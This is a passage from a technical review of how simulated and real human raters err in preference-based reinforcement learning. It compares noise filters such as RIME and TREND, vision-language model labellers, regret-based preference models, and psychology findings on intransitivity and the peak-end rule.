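The first two terms come from a short proof. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the model gives the true winner of each pair a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A flipped label marks the loser as the winner. The model gives the loser a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so the flipped label's loss is at least $-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho})$. For small ρ, this is close to $-\ln \rho + \rho/2$. If ρ = 0.2, for example, correct labels have losses of at most 0.2 and flipped labels have losses of at least 1.71, so any cut-off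 between those values separates the two groups.

The two ranges meet at ρ = 0.69, the loss when the model assigns both answers equal probability. The proof therefore guarantees a clean separation only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order. A filter is hardly needed by then, so its practical value depends on how well it works before that point.

Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. If a simulated rater flips labels at random, only the correct labels share a pattern, so the wrong ones keep a high loss for longer. But if the rater's mistakes also follow a pattern, the network may learn that pattern just as quickly.

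### RIME's results by error rate

*RIME* ran both methods five times at each error rate, with the number of labels held constant.

| Task (labels) | Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button press (10,000) | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
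| | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer (20,000) | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

The filter helped most at 20% label noise. At 30%, it no longer helped on Quadruped or Hammer with these label budgets. Doubling the number of labels at 30% noise raised RIME's return on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on the button task from 39% to 80%. With the same increase, PEBBLE's return rose from 230 to 431 and its success rate from 18% to 22%.

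Preparing the reward model was essential when labels were scarce. On Walker with 10% flips, adding the filter without the preparation lowered PEBBLE's return from 749 to 688. At 30% flips and 1,000 labels, the filter alone raised the return only from 431 to 457, while the full method reached 741. A filter that relies on a poor reward model rejects correct labels along with wrong ones. On the button task, where labels were plentiful, the filter alone increased success from 22% to 65% at the same error rate.

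A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the highest losses at each step, up to a maximum of 30%, achieved much of the same benefit. With 30% of labels flipped, it reached 74% on the button task, against 80% for RIME, and 295 on Quadruped, against 301. RIME had a clearer lead on Walker (741 against 572) and on the hammer task (59% against 38%). The simpler filter's 30% maximum matched the true error rate, which someone collecting labels from people wouldn't know.

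At higher error rates, extra labels helped little. With 45% flips on Walker, RIME's return was 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. Repeated labels can in principle average out random flips, but to measure a nearly even preference at a 45% flip rate, a learner needs about 100 times as many labels as it would without flips. With 50% flips, which makes the labels random, RIME still scored 217 with 10,000 labels. Returns of around 200 on Walker are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the rater.

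### TREND: three reward models choose labels for each other

A reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. To avoid this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three models, which start from different random weights and receive the labels in different orders. For each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss and passes them to the second. The second selects labels for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. The agent also learns to imitate one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task.

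Huang and colleagues tested the method on three robot-arm tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering) with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, five runs each. The success rate stayed above 80% even with 40% of labels flipped. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, although they had the same demonstrations.

The demonstrations contributed a lot to this result. With 40% of labels flipped on the button task, PEBBLE failed completely. The three-model filter raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. On the hammer task, the filter increased the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 labels, it thus kept roughly 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

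Like RIME, TREND relies on the premise that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones. It keeps a fixed 60% of the labels, which is also the share of correct labels at the highest error rate tested. Huang and colleagues note that this share should ideally match the rater's accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the clips

A person is presumably more likely to make a mistake when two clips look alike than when one robot walks and the other lies on its back. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to RIME when the flip probability depends on the clips. They began with a perfect rater and flipped its labels in several ways:

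- **Uniform:** every label has the same chance of being wrong, as with Mistake.
- **Distance:** errors are more likely when the two clips' states and actions are numerically close.
- **VAE:** as above, but a neural network first compresses each clip to a shorter list of numbers, and the distance is between those lists.
- **Magnitude:** errors depend on how much the clips differ in the force at the robot's joints or, for the arm, in how far its hand moves.
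- **Margin:** the rater gives the wrong answer for the pairs whose returns the learner's current reward model predicts to be closest.
- **Hybrids:** a weighted mixture of the margin rule with one of the distance, VAE or magnitude rules.
- **Adversarial:** the rater errs where the reward model is already most inclined to accept the wrong answer.

The tests covered error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on three locomotion tasks (Walker, Quadruped and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner) and three arm tasks, with five runs per setting. Besides RIME, Li and colleagues ran three methods without a noise filter: PEBBLE; RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where the reward models disagree; and SURF, which creates additional labels from its own confident predictions.

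Some of these raters are harsher than a person who can't tell two clips apart, who would guess and be right half the time. The margin rater, for example, is wrong every time on the pairs it selects, so asking again doesn't help. If two clips' average forces differ by 3 units, the magnitude rule as printed gives a flip probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so half of all labels would be wrong with clips in random order. The experiments must have used the rule differently to get error rates of 10% to 40%.

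The table shows the average final returns at an error rate of 30%, with RIME first and PEBBLE second.

| Error type | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Distance | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| VAE | 663 / 196 | 369 / 490 | 230 / 185 |
| Magnitude | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Margin | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
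| Distance hybrid | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |
| VAE hybrid | 267 / 428 | 433 / 440 | 150 / 102 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 / 216 | 403 / 356 | 130 / 149 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, RIME did worse with each of these error types than with uniform flips. On Walker, it did better with most of them. Across the three tasks, and including the adversarial rater, RIME did worse than with uniform flips in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. It usually did worst with the hybrids, but Li and colleagues tuned the mixture in the magnitude hybrid separately for each task and error rate, which makes it easier to find a damaging version.

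On Walker, the adversarial rater harmed RIME less than uniform flips did at all four error rates, although it should have been the most harmful. On the arm tasks, it was among the most harmful raters.

### Why the filter can miss these errors

RIME's thresholds show how margin errors pass its filter. With 30% flips on Walker, its loss threshold settled at 0.97, so it accepted any label to which the reward model gave a probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives the better of two similar clips a probability of 0.55, a wrong label has a loss of 0.80 and passes the filter. The margin rater gets all such pairs wrong, so the errors form a consistent pattern that the network learns.

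The hammer task is the clearest example of the type of error reversing a comparison between methods. With uniform flips at 30%, RIME's average return was 2,391 and PEBBLE's was 437. When the same share of errors followed the distance hybrid, RIME's return fell to 821 and PEBBLE's rose to 1,584. PEBBLE's rise is plausible because mistakes about similar clips with similar returns do little harm, and the labels for clearly different clips are nearly all correct. A filter can hurt training here if it discards some of those correct labels and keeps the wrong ones.

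Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can do better than RIME in most settings. They report that RIME failed to come first among the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. This is a demanding standard, since four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. Comparing RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, tests the filter more directly. The next table shows how often RIME had the higher final return in the published results, excluding the adversarial rater.

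| Task | Uniform flips | Errors that depend on the clips |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3 of 4 | 10 of 28 |
| Walker | 1 of 4 | 20 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 4 of 4 | 24 of 28 |
| Button press | 4 of 4 | 15 of 16 |
| Sweep into hole | 4 of 4 | 15 of 16 |
| Hammer | 4 of 4 | 9 of 16 |

By this count, RIME did worse than PEBBLE in 39 of 132 comparisons with clip-dependent errors, mostly on HalfCheetah and the hammer task. RIME's filter often failed, but it still improved results more often than it worsened them.

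Individual figures may be unreliable, since the same method can give very different results in different papers. With 30% uniform flips and 1,000 labels on Walker, *RIME* reports an average return of 741, while Li and colleagues got 363 with the same method and budget. This difference is larger than most of the differences between error types in Li and colleagues' table.

Li and colleagues also used Walker to test a remedy for distance errors, where the rater confuses similar clips. When the error rate was known, the learner dropped that share of the most similar pairs, which consistently improved on plain RIME. When the rate was unknown, dropping half of the labels still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions assume that the type of rater error is known.

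### Language models as raters

Some researchers now replace the human rater with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The mistakes come from the model itself rather than from a formula, but the experimenter can still measure them against the true reward.

Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm. The model received two images and a description of the goal, and chose the image closer to the goal. The learner didn't use pairs on which the model was uncertain. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with uniformly flipped labels at the same error rate. Returns closer to zero are better on the pole task, and higher returns are better on the football task.

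| Task | Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got almost half of the pole labels wrong, yet the agent learned a useful policy. The agent failed when the same share of labels was flipped uniformly at random. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's errors involved similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right. They concluded that their distance rule imitates the kind of error language models make.

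The rest of the table supports this conclusion less well. On the pole task, the two larger models' labels led to worse results than uniform flips did. None of the agents solved the football task, where the models sometimes overlooked a ball that the goal partly hid. Each experiment with the larger models was also run only once, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues got similar results with Gemini 1.5 Flash. It mislabelled 36.4% of pairs on the drawer task, where TREND still reached about 90% success, compared with about 20% for a method that used the labels unfiltered. On the hammer and button tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong and both methods performed poorly. These models are far behind those available at the end of 2026, so their error rates are a poor basis for predicting a current model's. The finding that errors cluster on similar images may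 be more likely to hold for newer models.

### Raters who judge one clip at a time

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted B-Pref's simulated raters, which compare segments, to label one segment at a time as good or bad. Each of 30 simulated users gives a segment a score S between 0 and 1, based on qualities such as stability and energy use, which users weight differently. Without noise, the user calls the segment good if S exceeds 0.5.

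Each of the noisy raters has a counterpart in this setting:

| B-Pref rater | Version for a single segment | Lower noise | Higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoc | says "good" with a softmax probability based on β(S − 0.5) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | gives later steps more weight in the score | discount of 0.9 | discount of 0.85 |
| Mistake | reverses the label at random | 10% | 20% |
| Skip | removes the label at random | 10% | 25% |
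| Equal | gives a half-good, half-bad label if S is close to 0.5 | within 0.1 | within 0.2 |

Skip changes the most. B-Pref's version depends on the quality of both segments, but this one deletes labels regardless of what the clip shows. It reduces the amount of data without specifically removing poor behaviour, so it doesn't test the same thing as B-Pref's version.

Stoc again depends on the scale of the score. Because S lies between 0 and 1, S − 0.5 is never greater than 0.5. With β = 1, the rater labels even a perfect segment good only 62% of the time, and with β = 0.5 only 56% of the time. This rater is only slightly better than chance at a setting that makes B-Pref's rater almost always correct on the robot-arm tasks.

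Kim and colleagues picked one of the five noise types at random for each label. This altered 16% of labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher one. By this report's calculation, Stoc accounts for about half of the altered labels at the lower setting. It reverses at least 38% of the fifth of labels assigned to it, while Mistake reverses only 10% of its fifth.

The PREC method sorts users with similar tastes into two, three or five groups and trains one policy per group. On four simulated robots, with 50 or 100 labels per user, it generally satisfied users better than training a single policy for everyone or a separate one for each person. This advantage largely persisted at both noise levels. Because the experiment mixes all five types of noise, it can't be used to tell which types PREC tolerates well. B-Pref's design, which changes one setting at a time, is more useful for that.

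### From simulated errors to human ones

*RIME* argues that a method that does well with several simulated raters is more likely to do well with people, but it acknowledges that the difference between human noise and the noise of B-Pref's raters needs further study.

On HalfCheetah, with the error rate fixed at 30%, RIME scored between 182 and 473 points depending on which pairs the rater got wrong. To choose between RIME and PEBBLE, one would therefore need to know how often people disagree with the task's reward and also whether their mistakes are spread evenly, concentrated on similar clips, or the result of consistently judging by something other than the reward.

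Training with a simulated rater can't show which errors people make or how often, because the experimenter chooses the simulated rater's errors and their frequency in advance. More runs would only measure the damage from those errors more precisely. Li and colleagues plan user studies to find out how often non-experts make the kinds of errors they simulated.

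## Studies of people: do they add up reward and choose by softmax?

B-Pref's simulated rater compares the total reward in each clip and, in its softmax version, errs more often when the totals are close. It is hard to test whether people do the same, because we can't directly observe the reward a person has in mind. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward before asking them to compare clips.

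### A delivery game with a known reward

In their game, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some cells hold a coin that adds 1 or a roadblock that subtracts 1. A coin at best cancels the penalty for a move, so collecting coins forever gains nothing. The researchers wanted people to spot bad driving easily but struggle to find the best route from most cells, as in many real tasks.

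The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The instructions avoided the word "reward" and gave every gain and loss in dollars. Between instructions, the subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two episodes on the map used in the experiment. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could choose either clip, "same" or "can't tell".

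Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed everyone who did badly on a test of the rules or had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The filter makes sense for comparing theories of preference, but it removes people for making gross errors, so the data can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

### Regret: judging the decisions in a clip

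The rival to summed reward in this study is regret, which measures how much the actions in a clip gave away. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best average return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the average return from taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

A clip in which every action was the best available has a regret of 0. The regret model keeps the softmax and replaces each segment's return with its regret, with the sign reversed. If actions have no random effects, as in the delivery game, most of the terms cancel:

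$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the goal is five moves away. A clip of two moves towards the goal leaves three to go, so its regret is 0. A clip of two moves away from it leaves seven to go, so its regret is 4. Both clips have a return of −2, so a rater who sums rewards picks each with probability 0.5. Under the regret model with β = 1, the rater picks the first clip with probability 0.98.

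The two rules can also give opposite answers. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so there is no penalty yet and the return is 0. In another clip, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall, which brings a small penalty. Summed reward favours the first clip, while regret favours the second because its driver did as well as possible from a bad position and the other driver turned a safe position into a bad one. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would side with regret, which seems likely.

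The walking robot's clips A and B present the same conflict. Clip A has the higher return, 1.9 against 1.8, but it ends with the robot on the floor, while clip B ends with it walking. By this report's own calculation, regret favours B as long as being on its feet leads to at least 0.05 more future reward for the robot than lying down. B-Pref's Myopic rater also picks B, but only because it gives little weight to the start of the clip. A person who prefers clips that end well may instead be thinking about what happens next.

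The choice of rule makes no difference for many pairs. If both clips start in equally good positions and end in equally good positions, the values cancel and regret ranks the clips by return. Two clips of robots walking steadily throughout are an example. The rules give different rankings mainly when clips include falls, recoveries, or progress that the reward doesn't yet reflect.

### How well each rule predicted people's choices

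For each rule, Knox and colleagues fitted a single scale factor, which serves as β, and measured the loss on held-out answers.

| Rule | Loss per answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing (0.5 for every pair) | 0.69 |
| Softmax on summed reward | 0.62 |
| Softmax on regret | 0.57 |

Regret did better, but neither rule predicts individual answers well. Regret's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each person's actual answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with a probability of about 0.54 for summed reward. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 whatever the rule predicts.

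A second analysis tests summed reward more directly by looking only at pairs of clips whose returns differ by the same amount. The researchers did this for differences of −1 and −2, the two values for which they had enough suitable data. Within each group, people's preferences varied with how much each clip improved or worsened the van's position, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This would not happen if people chose by softmax on summed reward. The result also counts against any other simulated rater whose error rate depends only on the difference in return.

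### Rewards learned from the same choices

Knox and colleagues then split the 1,812 preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set under each preference model, and computed the best policy for each learned reward. They scored the policies from 0 for random driving to 1 for the best possible driving, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences per set, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, and the regret model's policies scored slightly higher in nearly every set.

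On this evidence, assuming summed reward requires some extra labels but doesn't ruin the result. However, the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward learner, and without it that learner did worse than random driving.

Regret may produce better policies from human labels both because it describes people's choices more accurately and because its labels are more useful to a learner. In simulations on 100 other delivery maps, each rule learned from labels it had generated, and regret did better at every dataset size. Both rules described their rater perfectly in these simulations, so regret's labels are more useful even without a better fit to the rater, which agrees with Knox and colleagues' theorems about identifiability. Better policies from human labels are therefore weaker evidence about how people choose than the prediction losses are.

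The study used one map with no randomness, and its participants had learned the exact payoffs and driven the van themselves. Someone watching a simulated four-legged robot may have little idea what its best action would have been. Learning from regret also required knowing how actions change the state and re-estimating $V^*$ for each candidate reward, which is feasible on a grid but much harder for a robot.

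### Later alternatives to summed reward

Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) accounts for what the viewer knows. It scores a clip by its summed reward plus the value the person assigns to the final state. That value is a belief and can be wrong, whereas regret uses the true optimal value. Two people with the same goals could therefore disagree about the car and the wall if one of them thinks the driver can still brake.

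*SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from segment preferences without a reward model, describes its preference rule as falling between summed reward and regret. The rule includes an estimate of future return but assumes the viewer knows less about the environment than the regret model does.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the delivery-game data as its reason for not labelling short segments by summed reward. Its simulated rater compares whole trajectories instead. When two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, there is no later reward to consider, so regret and summed reward give the same preference in a deterministic environment. However, comparing whole trajectories gives the learner less information about which steps were good.

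### Changing people to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the existing formulas instead of looking for a better one. As before, all subjects learned the reward of their game. The table shows whether each intervention moved subjects' choices closer to the intended formula than those of a control group.

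| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's return or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in the van game, then test in a spaceship game | 10 | yes | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no significant effect |

The last intervention, changing the wording of the question, takes the least effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. The researchers also tried a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could lead to a bad outcome. In that version, neither the decision-making question nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?",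 significantly moved people towards the rule it was meant to encourage, although the new question unexpectedly moved them towards the regret rule.

The groups are small, and the significance tests treat each comparison as a separate sample even though one person typically supplied about 50. The p-values therefore make the smaller effects look more certain than they are. Regret training may have failed to transfer to the spaceship game because of fatigue, since those subjects reported more trouble focusing. They also had less room to improve, because in that game regret already fitted the untrained control group's choices better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to sum rewards. This control group result extends Knox and colleagues' finding to a second game, although the two research teams overlap.

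People who behave more like B-Pref's rater do not always give more useful answers. Subjects who had learned to sum rewards did so more faithfully than the control group, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what summed-reward labels can reveal.

In older experiments, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen". That wording is close to the question that moved people towards summed reward, so the contractors' choices may have fitted the standard formula better than those of people asked what they prefer.

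### One β for everyone

A model that replaces summed reward with regret still assumes a softmax with a single β. Experimenters can measure a person's β directly only when they already know the reward, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, so direct measurements are rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people judge language models' answers, and researchers estimate reliability from how well the annotators agree.

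*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator in MultiPref, a large dataset of such judgements. The scores averaged 0.646, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. If a score is taken as the chance of a correct answer, an annotator at 0.8 acts like a softmax rater with 3.4 times the β of an annotator at 0.6 for the same reward gap. Some annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. Reliability also varied considerably within a small group of annotators in a second dataset, HelpSteer2.

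Disagreement alone doesn't prove that people differ in reliability. In *Video2World* (2026), three people judged which video in each of 81 pairs reconstructed a scene more faithfully, and all three gave the same answer for only 31 pairs. Ignoring ties, three equally reliable raters who each pick the better video 71% of the time would agree just as often. Finding out whether raters differ in reliability or are all equally noisy would take many repeated queries to the same people.

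Reliability probably also varies between queries. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists methods that adjust β to the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise, or the difficulty of the question, judged by signs such as time spent. It proposes setting β separately for each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats differences between annotators as a basic problem for the standard model. B-Pref's Stoc rater uses β = 1 throughout.

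### Choices that go round in a circle

A softmax rater must also rank consistently. If it picks X over Y more than half the time, and Y over Z more than half the time, it must pick X over Z more often than it makes either of those choices. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people do this.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under certain conditions people's choices form predictable cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In his main experiment, each person chose between two gambles at a time, seeing each of the ten possible pairs of five gambles 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time.

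Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to that last step. Imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always holds meetings at the nearest of three places:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Over many weeks, the professor chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The majority choices form a circle, yet on every single day the professor has a perfectly consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, which must hold if a person always has some consistent ranking but the ranking may change:

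$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

A reanalysis of data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals found no more violations of transitivity than chance would produce.

This defends the consistency of people's preferences, but not the softmax. A softmax fitted to the professor's first two choice rates predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. The softmax that best fits all three rates gives A, B and C equal value, so it treats a person who follows a strict rule as choosing at random.

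Other researchers maintain that some circular preferences are real. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated his majority condition in ways their model predicts. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries with the same structure as non-transitive dice and found that circular preferences could be the most common pattern of choice. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for circular preferences and found substantial ones in real datasets from outside the laboratory. They point out that users of paired-comparison models rarely check for them.

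None of these studies used clips of robots, and several used options chosen to provoke circles. But ordinary labelling instructions, such as Christiano and colleagues' rule that height settles near-ties in distance walked, can also produce a circle. Suppose three robots move 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 metres, each slower robot stands taller than the one before, and a contractor treats any difference below 0.3 metres as a near-tie. The second robot then beats the first on height, the third beats the second on height, and the first beats the third on distance, so no reward function can explain the contractor's answers even though they follow the instructions exactly.

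### Errors that repeat

A softmax rater's errors are independent, so asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes an error less likely. If the rater picks the better clip 75% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is wrong less than once in a million. Suppose instead that one person in four has misunderstood the task and always picks the worse clip of that pair, while the others always pick the better one. A single answer from a random person is still right 75% of the time. But if one random person supplies all 101 answers, the majority is wrong with probability 0.25, and asking that person more times does not reduce this probability.

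The clearest evidence that people repeat their errors comes from watching them act. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who has taken a slow route to work four days running. A softmax model that knows the length of each route predicts the fastest one for the fifth day, because it treats each day as a new draw. Their alternative applies the softmax once, to whole policies:

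$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the person keeps the policy they have drawn. After four days on the slow route, this model predicts a fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well both models predicted a player's next action in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary softmax was no more accurate than guessing. The policy version did almost as well as a network trained on other recordings of human play, although it learned about each player only during a game of under three minutes.

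The study looked at players' actions rather than comparisons between clips. A player can repeat a clumsy move out of habit or because planning is hard, and neither reason applies in the same way to someone who watches two finished clips. The study therefore shows that independent errors are a poor default assumption about people, but not that raters repeat their mistakes.

For judgements, the closest evidence again concerns language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that inconsistency biased the results. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Symmetrical noise would have left the averages roughly unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a softmax-like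 model can describe a person who prefers one option in 75% of contexts for good reasons. They object that it treats this person the same as one who has no opinion or one who responds to the wording of the question. They expect stable preferences to be more common where one option is clearly better, which is probably true of many pairs of robot clips.

### Whether the softmax is good enough

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Novices and experts differ in what they can judge reliably, a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than a casual user, and a person's knowledge and energy change during a session. They call B-Pref a promising step but criticise it for using neither human data nor the literature on cognitive biases. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Lindner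 also objects to assuming fixed preferences with "some constant noise model".

The position paper poses 18 research questions and reports no experiment, so support for its claims has to come from other work. The reliability scores support the claim that feedback is personal, and the effect of rewording a question shows that context matters even when the reward stays the same. The claim about change over time has the least support here, almost entirely from the tired subjects in the spaceship game.

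The usual reply is that a model of the rater can be wrong and still produce a good reward. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that this holds for language models, because a reward model can choose the best of several answers by ranking them correctly, even if its predicted probabilities are off. In more than 12,000 training runs, they compared the standard softmax approach with ordinary classifiers, which don't need the softmax formula, and found the classifiers effective too. The delivery game offers some support from a task with many steps, since a learner with the wrong rule still drove near-optimally once it had enough well-chosen comparisons.

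Sun and colleagues' argument applies only partly to robots. They limit it to problems where the system picks one option at a time. An agent that adds up rewards over many steps needs to know their relative sizes as well as their order. If people judge by something other than summed reward, as in the car-and-wall example, the order may also be wrong.

The reply is also stronger for a learner than for a simulated rater, because a learner can assume the wrong formula and still end up with a useful reward, while a benchmark has to predict which method will work better with people. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of RIME and PEBBLE sometimes reversed when only the type of error changed. Lindner and El-Assady concede that simple models keep learning tractable and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. They still hope that better human models will let researchers test small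 changes to an algorithm in simulation, without running a user study each time.

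## Studies of people: recency, skipped queries and errors

B-Pref's remaining settings make the rater favour the end of a clip, skip some queries and make errors at a constant rate. Researchers still use these settings to simulate human mistakes. Kim and colleagues adopted them in 2026 to model realistic labelling errors, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five of B-Pref's perturbations to every query. But Lee and colleagues cite only a handbook of cognitive science and Chan and colleagues' simulations, both for the general claim that people are irrational, and no experiment on recency, skipping or errors. Evidence on these three behaviours has to come from psychology experiments and a few small studies in which people labelled clips of robots.

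### Memories of films, pain and effort

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In 1993, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed people short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. Viewers moved a slider to record how they felt from moment to moment, then rated the whole clip. *From Experience to Memory* recounts that the peak and the final moments predicted the overall rating best. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that viewers who didn't use the slider gave similar overall ratings. The slider therefore probably didn't cause the effect.

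*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another founding experiment. Subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total.

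A rater who added up the pain would choose the shorter trial. The peak-end rule explains the choice of the longer trial, but so does a recency discount, because the longer trial ends more mildly. A test that distinguishes the two needs a clip whose peak comes before its end. For example, if one four-step clip earns 0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, and another earns 0.5 at every step, the steady clip has the higher return, 2.0 against 1.7. It also scores higher with a recency discount of 0.9, 1.72 against 1.49. A rater who averages the peak and the end prefers the first clip, by 0.75 to 0.5.

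People also take the rest of an experience into account. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding mental task and again afterwards. The peak, the end and the average each helped to predict the later ratings, but the total did not. The two segments in a B-Pref query have the same length, so ranking them by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by total reward. The finding about the average therefore partly supports using the plain segment return.

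The peak-end rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the effect weakens weeks after the event, which hardly matters for a rater who answers within seconds. More relevantly, the classic demonstrations used intense experiences such as ice water and endoscopy. When people in three national samples rated an entire day, their average feeling best predicted the rating, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Watching a simulated robot is probably closer to an ordinary day than to ice water, and the rater is judging the robot's performance rather than their own feelings.

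### Rising and falling sequences of coins

In *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2015) studied a task closer to clip comparison. Participants watched two sequences of virtual coins of different sizes, with a new coin every 350 milliseconds, and then chose one sequence to keep. The researchers had already used an auction to measure how much each person valued coins of each size, so they knew the total value of each sequence to that person. In the main experiment, with 41 men, one sequence contained all the coins in the other plus extra ones. Successive coins got larger in one sequence and smaller in the other.

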